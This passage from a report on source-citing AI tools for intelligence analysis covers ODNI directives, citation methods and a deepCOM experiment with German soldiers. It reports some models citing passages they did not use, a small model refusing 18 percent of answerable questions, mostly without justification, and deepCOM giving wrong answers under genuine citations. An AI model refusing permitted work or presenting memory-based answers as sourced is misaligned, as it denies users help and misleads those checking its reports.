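| Classification of the document and of the extracted information | Available if the stored documents carry these markings |
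| Source descriptor | Usually missing, unless the tool copies one from the document |
| Source summary statement (strongly encouraged) | Missing; a few passages are not an assessment of all the sources |
| Record of sources that may change or disappear | The tool can keep a copy, if its makers provide for it |

deepCOM's passage about the 59 missiles shows what remains to be done. It opens with a complaint that political rhetoric is abstract and leaves out the human victims of war, so it probably comes from an opinion article. The article repeats a public announcement by President Trump, and an analyst following ICD 206 would look for that announcement. If it couldn't be found, a suitable source descriptor might read: "Opinion article repeating the president's announcement; no independent evidence of how many missiles reached the target."

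The same paragraph describes Al Shayrat as the airfield from which the chemical attack came. If someone asked deepCOM where the attack started, the paragraph would support the answer "Al Shayrat airfield". But Syria and Russia disputed the Western account of the attack, and someone who read only this paragraph wouldn't know that. To meet ICD 203, the analyst would have to find the other account and mention it.

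In one respect, the link does more than ICD 206 requires. An endnote identifies a document, which the reader then has to retrieve and search. The tool shows the source's words next to the claim, so checking may take seconds. ODNI wanted something similar in 2015, and ICD 206 instructs the agencies to develop direct access to cited material, using digital certificates to verify readers' identities. The directive also counts a single passage or quotation as a source, so an analyst can cite the passage the tool displays rather than the whole document.

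Not everyone is allowed to see every source. Agencies remove sourcing information before they release a report to the public, and may shorten an endnote if the full version would be more highly classified than the report. A question-answering tool has the same problem. If it generates an answer from a document the user isn't cleared to read, it can't show the passage, and the answer itself may reveal the secret. The simplest solution is to search only documents the user is allowed to open.

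In a crisis, ICD 206 also lets an agency send out a report without full sourcing if it issues a complete version within 30 days. A tool that saves the source passages as the analyst works could make the complete version much easier to produce, and might make the delay unnecessary.

### Citing the model itself

Neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 mentions AI. ODNI addressed AI in a supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, which covers information from public and commercial sources. According to Federal News Network, ODNI signed ICS 206-01 on 2 December 2024 to replace an unpublished standard from 2017. Pangea Research reports that the 2017 standard contained nothing on AI.

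Under ICS 206-01, analysts who use an AI tool have to cite it in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust the output. Pangea Research explains that the same model can produce quite different results with different settings or a different prompt (the instruction the user types). Zubic's checklist in *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name, the model version, performance figures and the origin of the training data. Users of a commercial model often can't supply the training data's origin, because many developers don't publish it.

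Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example of a source descriptor for generative AI. The example names a fictional platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the user's full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from National Geographic.

A reader of this descriptor knows what the user asked for, but not whether the report on Beijing is any good. The same prompt may produce a different report next time, and asking for citations doesn't guarantee that they are real. A reader who wanted to check a date in Beijing's history would find the passages from National Geographic far more useful.

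Pangea Research compares AI tools to human sources, likening training data to an informant's access and the accuracy rate to the informant's reliability. This makes sense when a model answers from its training alone, since there is no document to cite. It fits a tool like deepCOM less well, because the source for the missiles is the article, and the model is closer to a research assistant who found it. The rule about the most original source also suggests treating the article as the source. Analysts should therefore cite the article for the fact, and disclose the model if its wording or selection of material has shaped the report.

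Under ICS 206-01, if the provider isn't the original source, the citation should also show who created the data, where it is stored and what changes someone has made to it. A machine translation is presumably such a change, so the rule would apply to deepCOM's French article translated into German. The agency must keep a record for at least a year of any source that changes quickly and has influenced a report's conclusions. Generated answers can change from one request to the next, so it would be sensible to save them too. ICD 206 already lists chat transcripts among the sources that need a record, though in 2015 ODNI presumably meant chats between people.

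The standard therefore mostly concerns the quality of what reaches the reader. According to MeriTalk, it also directs agencies to limit sharing "unevaluated" open-source data. A generated answer that nobody has compared with its source passage seems to fit that description.

Jason Barrett, the official responsible for open-source intelligence across the agencies, called the standard "the first of several updates" in an interview reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a dated list of the published rules, shows no newer version of ICS 206-01 or ICD 206. The main addition since then is ICD 505, a separate directive on AI from January 2025. A bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) published in May has sections on improving the agencies' AI policies and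 standards and on clearly labelling AI outputs used in choosing targets.

### Rating sources and judgements

NATO forces commonly rate a raw report with a letter and a number. The letter is for the source and runs from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability cannot be judged). The number is for the information and runs from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (truth cannot be judged). The two are independent, so an improbable rumour from a usually reliable informant gets a B5.

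A question-answering tool can easily lose these ratings. If the rating is at the top of a report and the tool splits the report into passages, most of the passages will no longer contain it. Developers can prevent this by attaching the rating to every passage and displaying it with the text. The search may still rank an unreliable report first, because it looks for the passage closest to the question. And the analyst can't upgrade the information to a 1 just because three passages agree, since all three may come from newspaper articles based on one agency report.

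Analysts also rate their own conclusions. The deepCOM study used a probability scale and a confidence scale from NATO's doctrine for intelligence procedures. High confidence requires good information, evidence from more than one kind of collection, and the possibility of a clear judgement. Moderate confidence is for evidence that is open to several interpretations, or that is plausible but uncorroborated. Low confidence is for fragments and material of doubtful reliability. Read strictly, the confidence scale rules out high confidence for any conclusion that rests on a single passage, however clearly that passage answers the question.

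The NATO and American probability scales use similar words for different ranges. On the NATO scale used in the deepCOM study, "likely" meant 60 to 90 percent. On the American scale in ICD 203, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. A probability of 85 percent is therefore "likely" on the NATO scale but "very likely" on the American one. A probability of 57 percent is an "even chance" on the NATO scale but "likely" on the American one.

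German analysts work with reports from allies, and a model that condenses and translates them may well replace one of these terms with another that sounds equivalent. An analyst who sees only the answer can't notice the change. An analyst who also sees the passage can check which word the original author chose, and can look up the scale if the document identifies its origin.

Under ICD 203, an American report also must not combine a level of confidence with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Confidence refers to the basis of the judgement, and likelihood to the event. A model shortening a report could easily merge "An attack is likely" and "We have low confidence in this judgement" into one sentence, which would break the rule even though the report supports both halves.

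### Who owns the analysis?

McMahon asks whether analysts who use generative AI can still meet ICD 203. He focuses on two of its nine tradecraft standards, the separation of information from judgement and the analysis of alternatives, because they are easy to test with a simple tool and a small set of documents. He reports no such test, so his conclusions are requirements for a tool rather than findings about one.

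His first requirement is that the tool cites source documents, so that an analyst can view the original material, match it with the answer and recreate the finding. The tool should also mark wording copied exactly from a document, for instance with quotation marks. deepCOM shows its sources but doesn't mark copied wording.

McMahon also wants tools to keep facts separate from interpretation. In his example, a surveillance team follows a suspected spy who drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and then stops at the side of the road. Summarising this only as driving "evasively" replaces the observations with a conclusion. The tool should report what the team saw. If it also suggests that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance, it should cite a source on how people do that, so that the analyst can decide whether the source applies to this case.

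To check a judgement, the analyst needs to see the assumption behind it as well as the source passage. The team's report supports the statement that the driver ran red lights, but it supports "evasively" only with an assumption about why people drive like that. The driver might have been drunk or lost. To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool would also have to offer another plausible explanation and say why it is less convincing.

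McMahon thinks that AI tools may well manage all this. He worries more that analysts may stop distinguishing the tool's suggestions from their own thinking. He cites studies of office workers in which some people did better with AI, while others relied on it too heavily and fell "asleep at the wheel". He warns that the consequences could be catastrophic in intelligence work.

McMahon therefore argues that the human analyst must be responsible for the analysis, and proposes an addition to ICD 203. Analysts who use generative AI would have to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The proposal covers only assessments and judgements. It doesn't require analysts to declare every use of AI, because they often can't know whether someone used it to sort or process the data before it reached them.

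Ownership matters because the person who receives a report usually can't check it. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and sense-making to an intelligence service. When the analyst passes some of the reading on to a model, that adds a step to the delegation that the commander may not know about.

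Seven months after McMahon's report, ODNI adopted much of his position, but in a new directive, ICD 505, rather than in ICD 203. Under ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), intelligence personnel remain responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge and reject what the AI recommends. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. ICD 505 has no direct equivalent of McMahon's demand for independent judgement, but its duty to inform recipients goes further than his proposed text.

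Where relevant, ICD 505 also requires agencies to build and use AI so that personnel can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206, and to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. A tool that gave answers without sources would make these requirements very difficult to meet. It would also be unfair to hold analysts accountable for a claim they had no means of checking.

However, most of the directive doesn't apply to AI that is free to the public, if the agency hasn't modified it and uses it on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot about a published news story may therefore be using a tool that wasn't designed to meet ICD 206. The analyst's own duties under ICD 203 and ICD 206 still apply when the result goes into a report.

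Accountability also requires updating an answer when new evidence arrives, even after the analyst has checked the passage. McMahon adds a second report to his surveillance example, which establishes that the suspect wasn't driving the car, and he expects the tool to revise its findings. If it doesn't, it can show a genuine passage from the first report under an answer that is now wrong.

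## How does the tool link an answer to a passage?

To show a passage under an answer, the software needs a record of where each piece of text in the collection came from. It starts this record when a report enters the collection.

### From report to numbered passage

Solopova and colleagues have published the whole process behind GeopoliticalQA, the test based on 415 reports about conflicts and sanctions. They first converted each report into plain text that kept its headings. Their software then split the text at those headings into passages, typically about a paragraph long, and stored each passage with its section title, page number, position in the text, and pointers to the passages before and after it.

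An analyst needs the page number for an endnote. The tool can use the position to highlight the right lines in the original, and the pointers to show the neighbouring text when a passage needs context, for example because it starts with "He also said".

Many reports have no useful headings, so software may instead split them after a fixed number of sentences. The Next Wave explains that each ten-sentence segment in the NSA-led search study shared five sentences with the next. A sentence at the end of one segment therefore also appears in the middle of another, with text on both sides. But the overlap makes the collection much larger, and in this study about 11 million pages became 113.5 million segments.

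When someone asks a question, the search picks a few passages, eight in the case of GeopoliticalQA. The software numbers them and adds them to the prompt with the question and instructions. Solopova and colleagues told the model to cite the number of the passage that contains each fact, and not to add names from general knowledge. If a question called for inference, the model had to mark its inferences with words such as "may" or "could".

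If the passages did not contain an answer, the model had to reply with a fixed phrase, which software can easily recognise as an abstention. Small models overused this option. Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, refused to answer 18 percent of the questions in a test where the researchers gave it the right passages, and most of its refusals were unjustified.

Here is a short invented example. An analyst asks whether the runway at Velna airfield is usable, and the search returns three passages.

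| No. | Passage | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Satellite pictures from 6 June show two craters on the western half of the runway at Velna." | Report A, page 4 |
| 2 | "Transport aircraft resumed landings at Velna on 9 June, using the eastern half of the runway." | Report B, page 2 |
| 3 | "The garrison at Velna received new air-defence radars in May." | Report C, page 11 |

The model writes: "Two craters have damaged the western half of the runway at Velna (1). Transport aircraft have used the eastern half since 9 June (2)." The tool finds the 1 in brackets and looks up passage 1 in its records, which list it as characters 8,210 to 8,300 of Report A, on page 4. It then turns the number into a link that opens that page with the passage highlighted, and does the same for the 2. The model didn't cite passage 3, so the tool can leave it out or list it as unused.

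### Citing while writing

In the Velna example, the model writes the citations as part of the answer. It generates each citation number the same way it generates words.

This method guarantees that the link leads to a real document. The model can only pick from a numbered list, so the software can reject a 4 when there are only three passages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a system can't invent web addresses if it retrieves only from a fixed, known collection.

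The model can still write the wrong number. If it had put a 3 after the sentence about the craters, the link would have worked but opened a passage about radars. Models also leave some sentences without a number. Developers can reduce such mistakes with extra training. *C²-Cite* (2026), for example, describes a training method meant to tie each citation marker more closely to the content it cites.

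A model can also answer from its training data and then cite a passage that it didn't use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested how often this happens. They asked six small open models factual questions, with five passages for each question. They picked a fact that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a year, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that still gave the original fact must have remembered it, because the passages no longer contained it.

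The models answered from memory in 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the cases the researchers could determine. In one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest to 13.3 percent for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. The four larger models tested put a citation on at least 89 percent of their answers from memory, about as often as on answers from the passages. An earlier study of one large commercial model, using a different test, found that up to 57 percent of citations were attached to answers from memory.

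The size of the change also mattered. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, one mid-sized model answered from memory in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 16.3 percent when they moved it by more than a century. Models may therefore be more likely to ignore a passage if it contradicts what they learned, which is a problem for intelligence work because surprising reports are often the important ones. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model in the family gave the date from the passage, added the date it remembered, and said the source seemed wrong, which is a more useful response.

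What the model learned in training usually agrees with the passage, so the passage still supports the answer. Mismatches arise when the reports are newer than the training data. A model might name a brigade's former commander but cite a report that names his successor. An analyst who opens the passage will see the mistake.

### Searching for support after writing

A tool can also let the model write the answer without citations, then search for a passage that matches each sentence. This is less common. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found that 58 percent of the methods that rely on outside documents retrieve them before the model writes, and 18 percent search afterwards.

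Some systems do both. Sauer, Vanderbeek and Lim describe one such system in *Leveraging Language Models for Textual Retrieval in the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*. It writes short reports to help readers judge whether a news article is trustworthy. The model answers a series of questions from retrieved text, and the software combines the answers into a report. The software then splits the report into sentences and uses embeddings to match each sentence with the most relevant source.

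This method can give every sentence a link, and it works with any model because the model doesn't have to follow instructions about citations. It may also find good evidence that the model was never given. But Sauer and colleagues overstate its reliability when they say that the matching ensures every statement is traceable to verifiable evidence, because some source is always the closest, even if it doesn't support the sentence. If the answer said "Fighter jets have returned to Velna", the software would probably attach the passage about transport aircraft, and the sentence would look documented. A minimum similarity would filter out the worst matches, though a passage can be very similar to a sentence and still contradict it.

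In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards on four datasets, almost always using the same small model. Citing while writing tended to produce fewer but more accurate citations. On a set of factual claims to verify, it scored 94 percent for citation correctness but supplied only 27 percent of the expected citations, while adding them afterwards scored 75 percent and supplied 74 percent.

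Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes work, and citing while writing only for strict checking of individual claims. Two people who reviewed sample outputs also preferred the later citations. They found all claims properly backed in 78 percent of cases, against 69 percent for citing while writing. These averages include versions without retrieval, so they are a poor guide to a tool that always searches first. An analyst may also prefer a sentence with no citation to one with a doubtful citation, because the gap is visible.

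### Copying exact quotations

The tool can also require the model to quote the words that support each statement. For the second sentence about Velna, the model would name passage 2 and copy "Transport aircraft resumed landings at Velna on 9 June". The software then checks that the quotation is genuine by searching the document for those exact words, which requires no judgment about their meaning.

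This mechanical check works only on copied text. "Transport aircraft have used the eastern half since 9 June" is a fair paraphrase of passage 2, but the passage doesn't contain that exact wording. To confirm the sentence, a person or another model has to compare its meaning with the passage's.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* that models' quotations often differed from the original by a few words. They tried two remedies on two small models. In one, while the model is writing a quotation, the software blocks any next piece of text that would depart from the document, so after "Transport aircraft resumed" the model can only continue with "landings". This guarantees an exact copy, but the model sometimes fails to complete the required format, and the software then has to discard the answer or start again.

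The other remedy lets the model write freely and then looks for the most similar stretch of text in the cited document. The researchers measured similarity by word overlap:

overlap = number of words the two texts share / number of different words in both together

The software accepted a match when the word overlap was 0.7 or higher. Suppose a report contains "Troops did not cross the river on 3 May" and the model copies it without "not". The two texts share eight of nine words, so the overlap is 0.89 and the software accepts the match. This does no harm if the tool shows the analyst the sentence from the report, but if it shows the model's version, the analyst reads the opposite of what the report says.

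*Understanding before verifying* (2026), a paper on checking citations in research articles, describes software that combines strict and loose matching. The software first looks for a sentence identical to the quotation, then for one that contains the quotation or is contained in it, and only then for one that shares enough words with it. A tool for analysts could do the same and label the loose matches, since only the stricter steps show that the quoted wording is genuine.

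Both remedies greatly improved one model's score for quoting the right evidence on general-knowledge questions, from 13 out of 100 with instructions alone to 55 with restricted writing and 62 with matching afterwards. The other model's score on biomedical questions fell from 29 to 21 with either remedy. Yeginbergen and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding the right document than the right lines in it. The order of the documents also seems to matter. Prompts for the biomedical questions contained five documents on average, and 82 percent of the citations went to the first two.

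An exact quotation can also mislead. The words "its artillery had shelled the hospital" come from the ministry's denial, but their meaning is reversed when they are quoted alone, so the analyst still has to read the surrounding text.

deepCOM's summaries are a compromise between copying and free writing. To limit the outside knowledge that the model added, Nitzl and colleagues preferred a method that mainly leaves out parts of sentences. Software could check that the remaining words all come from the original, but not that the omitted words were unimportant. For deepCOM's answers, they report that references to the full text always appear, but don't explain how the tool chooses them.

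### How long should a passage be?

An answer that links to a whole report is slow to check. At 240 words a minute, an analyst needs about 50 minutes to read a 12,000-word report, but only half a minute to read a 120-word paragraph. A single sentence is often too short to cite because it can't be understood without the sentences around it. For example, a reader who sees only "They withdrew the next morning" can't tell who withdrew or from where.

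Models also cite single sentences badly. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, a Johns Hopkins University study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 585 questions together with the complete documents. They divided the documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked the models to cite the blocks. For fairness, they compared only statements that cited about the same total amount of text.

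Citations were worst with blocks of one or two sentences and usually best with blocks of four to eight. For example, when a model with 70 billion parameters cited between 8 and 15 sentences in total, its citations scored 0.37 out of 1 with single sentences and 0.67 with blocks of eight. Block size had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

In one example, the answer depended on a family relationship involving a man called Alberic III, and the evidence was spread over three sentences. When citing single sentences, the model chose the one that contained his name, which didn't state the relationship. The answer was right, but a reader couldn't have confirmed it from the citation. When the three sentences formed one block, the citation was sufficient.

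The scoring favored longer blocks, because a block counted as relevant if any part of it was. Wang and colleagues reply that another part of the score, which measures whether the cited text as a whole supports the statement, doesn't have this bias and usually got worse with the largest blocks. This makes the case for medium-sized passages fairly convincing.

The study didn't measure how long people take to check a citation. The researchers labelled 200 statements themselves and felt they often had to read beyond a citation of one or two sentences. With blocks of 16 or more sentences, they felt their effort went into finding the relevant part. A sensible design for analysts would probably cite a paragraph, highlight the most relevant sentence, and let them click to see the surrounding text.

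### SmartBook

*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a research system that applies some of these ideas to whole intelligence reports. SmartBook turns news articles into situation reports, which describe the state of a crisis and how it might develop. The researchers designed it after interviews and design sessions with ten intelligence analysts, who wanted sources they could trace. Their main example was the war in Ukraine.

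SmartBook divides the news into two-week periods and groups the articles by event. For each event, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, writes questions that a commander might ask, such as whether Russia is positioning forces for further action. A smaller model searches the articles for sentences that answer each question, and another model scores how well each sentence answers it. GPT-4 then receives the five best sentences with their surrounding text and writes a summary with citations.

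The analyst can trace any part of the summary to the claim it is based on, then to the article and the text around the claim. The screen also shows a rating of the news outlet's political bias. This helps an analyst more with a source descriptor than a link alone would, though a newspaper's bias rating is of little use in judging an anonymous official it quotes.

Picking out claims before writing seems to have improved the summaries. Evaluators rated 50 of them on how well they answered the question, and SmartBook averaged 4.23 out of 5, compared with 3.85 when the same model received whole articles. Citations appeared in 97 percent of SmartBook's sentences, but when an experienced analyst edited 94 summaries to a professional standard, most of the work was still adding evidence.

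### Checking an answer claim by claim

In SmartBook, the model that writes the summary also provides the citations. The NSA-led team built a prototype that independently compares a finished summary with its sources. According to The Next Wave, the software extracts assertions from both texts by identifying people, places and organisations and the relationships between them. It can then compare the assertions in two ways.

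One method uses question answering to check a summary against its source. Suppose the source says that the militia handed the bridge to the army, and the summary says that the army handed it to the militia. The software turns the source's statement into a question, "Who handed over the bridge?", with "the militia" as the expected answer. A model then answers the question from the summary. Its answer is "the army", so the texts are inconsistent. The software also generates questions from the summary and has the model answer them from the source, which helps it find additions as well as omissions.

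The other way is to turn each assertion into an embedding and look for a close neighbour in the other text. An assertion in the summary with no close neighbour in the source may be a hallucination, while the summary may have left out an assertion in the source that has no close neighbour in the summary. This method is simpler, but the two versions of the bridge story contain the same words and would probably have very similar embeddings.

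The prototype's display uses only the embedding method. It shows the source on the left and the summary on the right, with lines connecting related assertions, and marks them in three colours:

- green for a direct match
- purple for a similar meaning
- yellow for an assertion with no source found

Source material that the summary doesn't use stays white, so an analyst can also look for important omissions. Yellow marks where the analyst should start checking. The analyst should also check purple text carefully, since a changed date or a reversed relationship could easily be marked purple. The team reports no accuracy figures for its prototype, so readers can't tell from the article how often a green mark is wrong. The team is also looking for signs of uncertainty in a model's internal activity, but that work is at an earlier stage.

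*HemingwAI* (Adams, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool for defence users that breaks an answer into simple claims, searches a reference collection for evidence on each, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The yellow mark combines the last two categories, but a contradicted claim is probably a mistake, while an unverifiable one may only need another source. On random samples of 100 question-answer pairs from a public test, the tool was 11 to 21 percent better at recognising hallucinations than Llama 3.2, a small model that judged the answers itself. Llama 3.2 is a weak baseline, and the company that makes the tool ran the comparison.

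Automatic checkers can also miss plain contradictions. In the experiment with altered facts, Abbas and colleagues tried a common type of checker, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. When a model answered from memory, it gave the original date, which contradicted the date in the cited passage. On one model's answers, the checker scored 0.53 at telling these cases from properly sourced ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, it rated the answers from memory as better supported.

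## What happened when soldiers used such a tool under time pressure?

In a randomised experiment, Nitzl and colleagues gave soldiers half an hour to brief a commander on the Khan Shaykhun gas attack. Soldiers using deepCOM scored well above those using a plain keyword search. The experiment is still the best public evidence on whether such a tool helps with intelligence work, but it tested the whole tool at once, so it is unclear how much the source passages contributed.

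### Half an hour and 50 articles

The participants were active-duty soldiers, aged 20 to 33, who were taking a German master's course in intelligence and security studies. The researchers recruited 30, randomly assigned them to two groups, and excluded one for technical reasons. That left 14 with the AI functions and 15 without.

Both groups used the same browser interface and the same 50 articles. The control group's version ranked articles by counting keywords, showed the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary, and had no labels for people and places. The experiment therefore can't show that deepCOM would beat a good keyword search such as BM25.

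The scenario was set on 7 April 2017, the day after President Trump announced the missile strike. A commander wanted a written briefing, and the soldiers had to find the useful articles among many irrelevant ones. The list of sources includes a piece about food bikes in Berlin, several market reports, and a satirical Der Postillon article about murder no longer being acceptable when poison gas is involved.

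The soldiers had 25 minutes for 21 questions, or about 71 seconds each. They answered in a few key points, in their own words, and cited at least one source per answer. The software then switched to a second part, in which they had five minutes to assess 19 statements, or about 16 seconds each. For each statement, such as "The chemical gas released is exclusively sarin", they chose a probability and a level of confidence.

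To decide what counted as correct, Nitzl and colleagues gave the same questions to seven military analysts who had served for 21.5 years on average. The analysts used the control group's version without a time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The researchers turned the analysts' answers into a scoring list worth one to three points per question.

### Clear gains on short factual questions

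The soldiers with the AI functions averaged 18.2 points and the control group 11.5. The table shows the average scores for each block of questions.

| Subject of the questions | AI functions | Keyword search | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time of the attack, and who controlled the area | 3.57 | 2.47 | 0.002 |
| Evidence for and against a gas release, and the substances used | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.365 |
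| Dead and injured, their legal status, and material damage | 3.57 | 2.13 | below 0.001 |
| Whom Germany, the US and Russia blamed | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.061 |
| How the gas got out, according to each side | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.219 |
| Target, participants and weapons of the American strike | 3.21 | 1.40 | 0.053 |
| German, Syrian and Russian reactions to the strike | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.378 |
| All questions | 18.21 | 11.47 | 0.007 |

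The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the AI functions made no difference. For the total, it is 7 in 1,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the benefit is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, of about 2 to 12 points.

The gains were clearest on questions with a short factual answer, such as who controlled the area ("insurgents") or how many people were injured ("between 100 and 400"). They were less certain on factual questions with several possible answers. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference on questions that needed a longer, more argumentative answer. They conclude that the functions help less as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

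The scores support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The AI group scored 71 percent higher than the control group on how the gas got out and 73 percent higher on the reactions to the strike, compared with 45 percent higher on place, time and control of the area. But individual scores on the argumentative questions varied so much that 29 soldiers were too few to separate a real gain from luck. The researchers therefore failed to show a benefit on those questions, but they did not rule one out.

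The order of the questions also makes the comparison less reliable. Both groups solved fewer and fewer questions towards the end of the 25 minutes, and two of the three argumentative blocks came late. The block on evidence for a gas release better supports the researchers' view, since it came early and the AI group still gained only 14 percent. However, it contained a question that the tool got wrong.

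### The trick questions

The two trick questions asked which other nations took part in the American air strike and what suggested a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas. The correct answers were "None" and "Nothing". deepCOM's AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit.

Nitzl and colleagues don't print the wrong answers, but the list of articles suggests where such passages might have come from. The collection included a BBC overview of reactions to the air strike around the world and a Times of Israel report of Israeli leaders praising it. Both probably mention the strike and name several countries, so a search for similar meaning would rank them highly.

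The question about the explosion is subtler. The collection included Russian news reports of a conventional bombing, but Russia and Syria said the bombs hit a gas store and released the gas. No side disputed that gas escaped, so a passage reporting their account fits everything in the question except the words "without the release of poison gas".

A tool that could decline to answer might have avoided both errors. Instead, deepCOM gave the soldiers a wrong answer with a real article underneath, and a soldier who copied both would have met the formal requirement to cite a source. The right answer, "None," was harder to document because no single passage is likely to say that no other country took part. A soldier who wrote it had to cite an article that described the strike and mentioned only American forces.

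The tool's wrong answers don't seem to have put its users at a disadvantage. In the published results, the AI group averaged more points than the control group on every question except the one about Germany's reaction to the strike. Judging by the order of the question list, the AI group also did better on both trick questions. Some soldiers with the tool may have read the passage and rejected the answer, or found the right one elsewhere in the articles. Some in the control group may have run out of time before the air strike question, which came seventeenth. Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many soldiers copied the wrong answers, and both groups did poorly on the question about the explosion.

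### Probability and confidence

In the second part, the researchers measured how far each soldier's probability estimate was from the experts' average. The distance averaged 0.851 in the AI group and 1.039 in the control group, so the soldiers with the tool were about 18 percent closer. Judging by the captions, the unit is probably the standard deviation for each statement rather than a step on the five-point probability scale.

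This result only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.047, and most of it comes from two of the six blocks. One was about which gas the attack released. The experts were almost unanimous that a gas other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two was "highly unlikely", and most of the AI group agreed, while the control group's average was "unlikely". The other was about the aim of the US strike. Nitzl and colleagues think the control group did worse on this block because it had got through fewer articles and knew less about the background. On damage to the airfield, the control group was slightly closer to the experts.

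Several statements were about the future, such as whether Russia would expand its air defences in Syria. The study compared these estimates with the experts' opinions rather than with what happened later, so estimates closer to the experts' weren't necessarily more accurate.

The tool made no significant difference to the soldiers' confidence. Overall, the soldiers averaged 2.02 on the three-point scale, compared with 2.38 for the experts. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that the time limit left both groups feeling they had missed something in the articles, which seems plausible. The soldiers' caution may also have been correct. Under NATO's scale, analysts need evidence from more than one kind of collection to express high confidence, and every text in the exercise was an article from a public website, so on a strict reading neither the soldiers nor the experts should have chosen "high".

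### What the soldiers thought of the tool

Only the 14 soldiers with the AI functions rated them. They gave the automatic summaries 4.2 out of 5, the AI search 3.4, and the labels for names and places 3.1. They rated the gain in speed at 3.9. On a standard questionnaire about ease of use, deepCOM scored 86 out of 100, above the usual average of 68. Learning the interface rarely took more than five minutes.

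The question-answering function, which shows source passages with its answers, was therefore only moderately popular, although soldiers said in interviews that its direct answers could save time. They may have liked the summaries more because these helped with every article. Six professional American analysts responded similarly to *VisPile* (2025), a tool for exploring collections of documents. Each tried it for an hour, mostly testing functions that helped them avoid reading, and one praised its many "features for not reading documents".

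Three of the German soldiers planned to use the labels to find relevant articles, but gave up when they saw obvious mistakes, such as people labelled as places. A wrong answer to one of the trick questions would have looked like any other answer, so the soldiers had less reason to stop using the search.

The researchers' estimate of the time saved is weak. In the first version of their paper, from December 2024, Nitzl and colleagues compared the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes with the AI group's 30 minutes and inferred a "massive time saving". But the researchers set the 30 minutes themselves, and the control group finished just as quickly. In the May 2025 journal version, they say only that AI can lead to time savings. A fair test of speed would let both groups work until they reached the same quality, then compare their times.

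### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, on this task, young soldiers in a hurry did better with three AI functions than with a basic word search. It can't show which function helped. Perhaps the summaries helped most, as the ratings suggest, or perhaps the direct answers did.

It also can't show whether the source passages made any difference, because every soldier who got generated answers got passages with them. The difference the researchers measured and the one needed to judge the passages are:

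measured benefit = score with answers, passages, summaries and labels − score with keyword search

benefit of passages = score with answers and passages − score with answers alone

The second calculation needs a group that sees answers without passages, and the experiment had none. It therefore doesn't test a claim that Nitzl and colleagues make in the journal version, that full text references increase the reliability of the answers and reduce hallucination. They add that hallucinations can still make the answers hard to trust fully. The claim replaced their original reason for showing passages, which was that the model's way of reaching an answer isn't always comprehensible or correct. If the software only displays a passage below a finished answer, the passage can't change what the model wrote.

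Neither version of the paper reports how often soldiers opened a full article, how long they looked at a passage, or whether they changed an answer after reading one. These records would have helped show whether soldiers used the passages to check answers. Soldiers had to cite sources, but they could copy an article's title without reading the passage. Even then, the passage would have saved them from searching for something to cite. A future trial should measure checking separately from this convenience, for example by planting wrong answers and counting how many users catch.

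The scoring had limits too. Soldiers could at best match the experts, and on two questions the AI group averaged full marks. If the tool helped someone find a fact that all seven experts had missed, that wouldn't have raised their score. Nitzl and colleagues also don't report whether the scorers knew which group a soldier belonged to. One of the four researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, the company that built the tool, so blind scoring would have made the result more convincing.

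It is unclear how far the result applies to other analysts and tasks. Nitzl and colleagues assume that experienced analysts would see even more value in the tool than students do. But they might see less, because someone with 20 years of practice may already know which article to open. The test also used only one scenario, with texts from a few days in April 2017. An analyst reconciling several years of reports would also have to deal with answers that were once correct but are now outdated.

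The language model is at least two years old. A current model would probably write better answers and recognise more often when the articles don't contain an answer, so the failure on both trick questions can't be used to estimate the error rate of a tool built today. A repeat with a newer model would need many more people, especially to compare answers with and without passages. The overall gap in the deepCOM experiment was about one standard deviation. Researchers would need about 63 soldiers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect half that size.

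### Other tests with analysts

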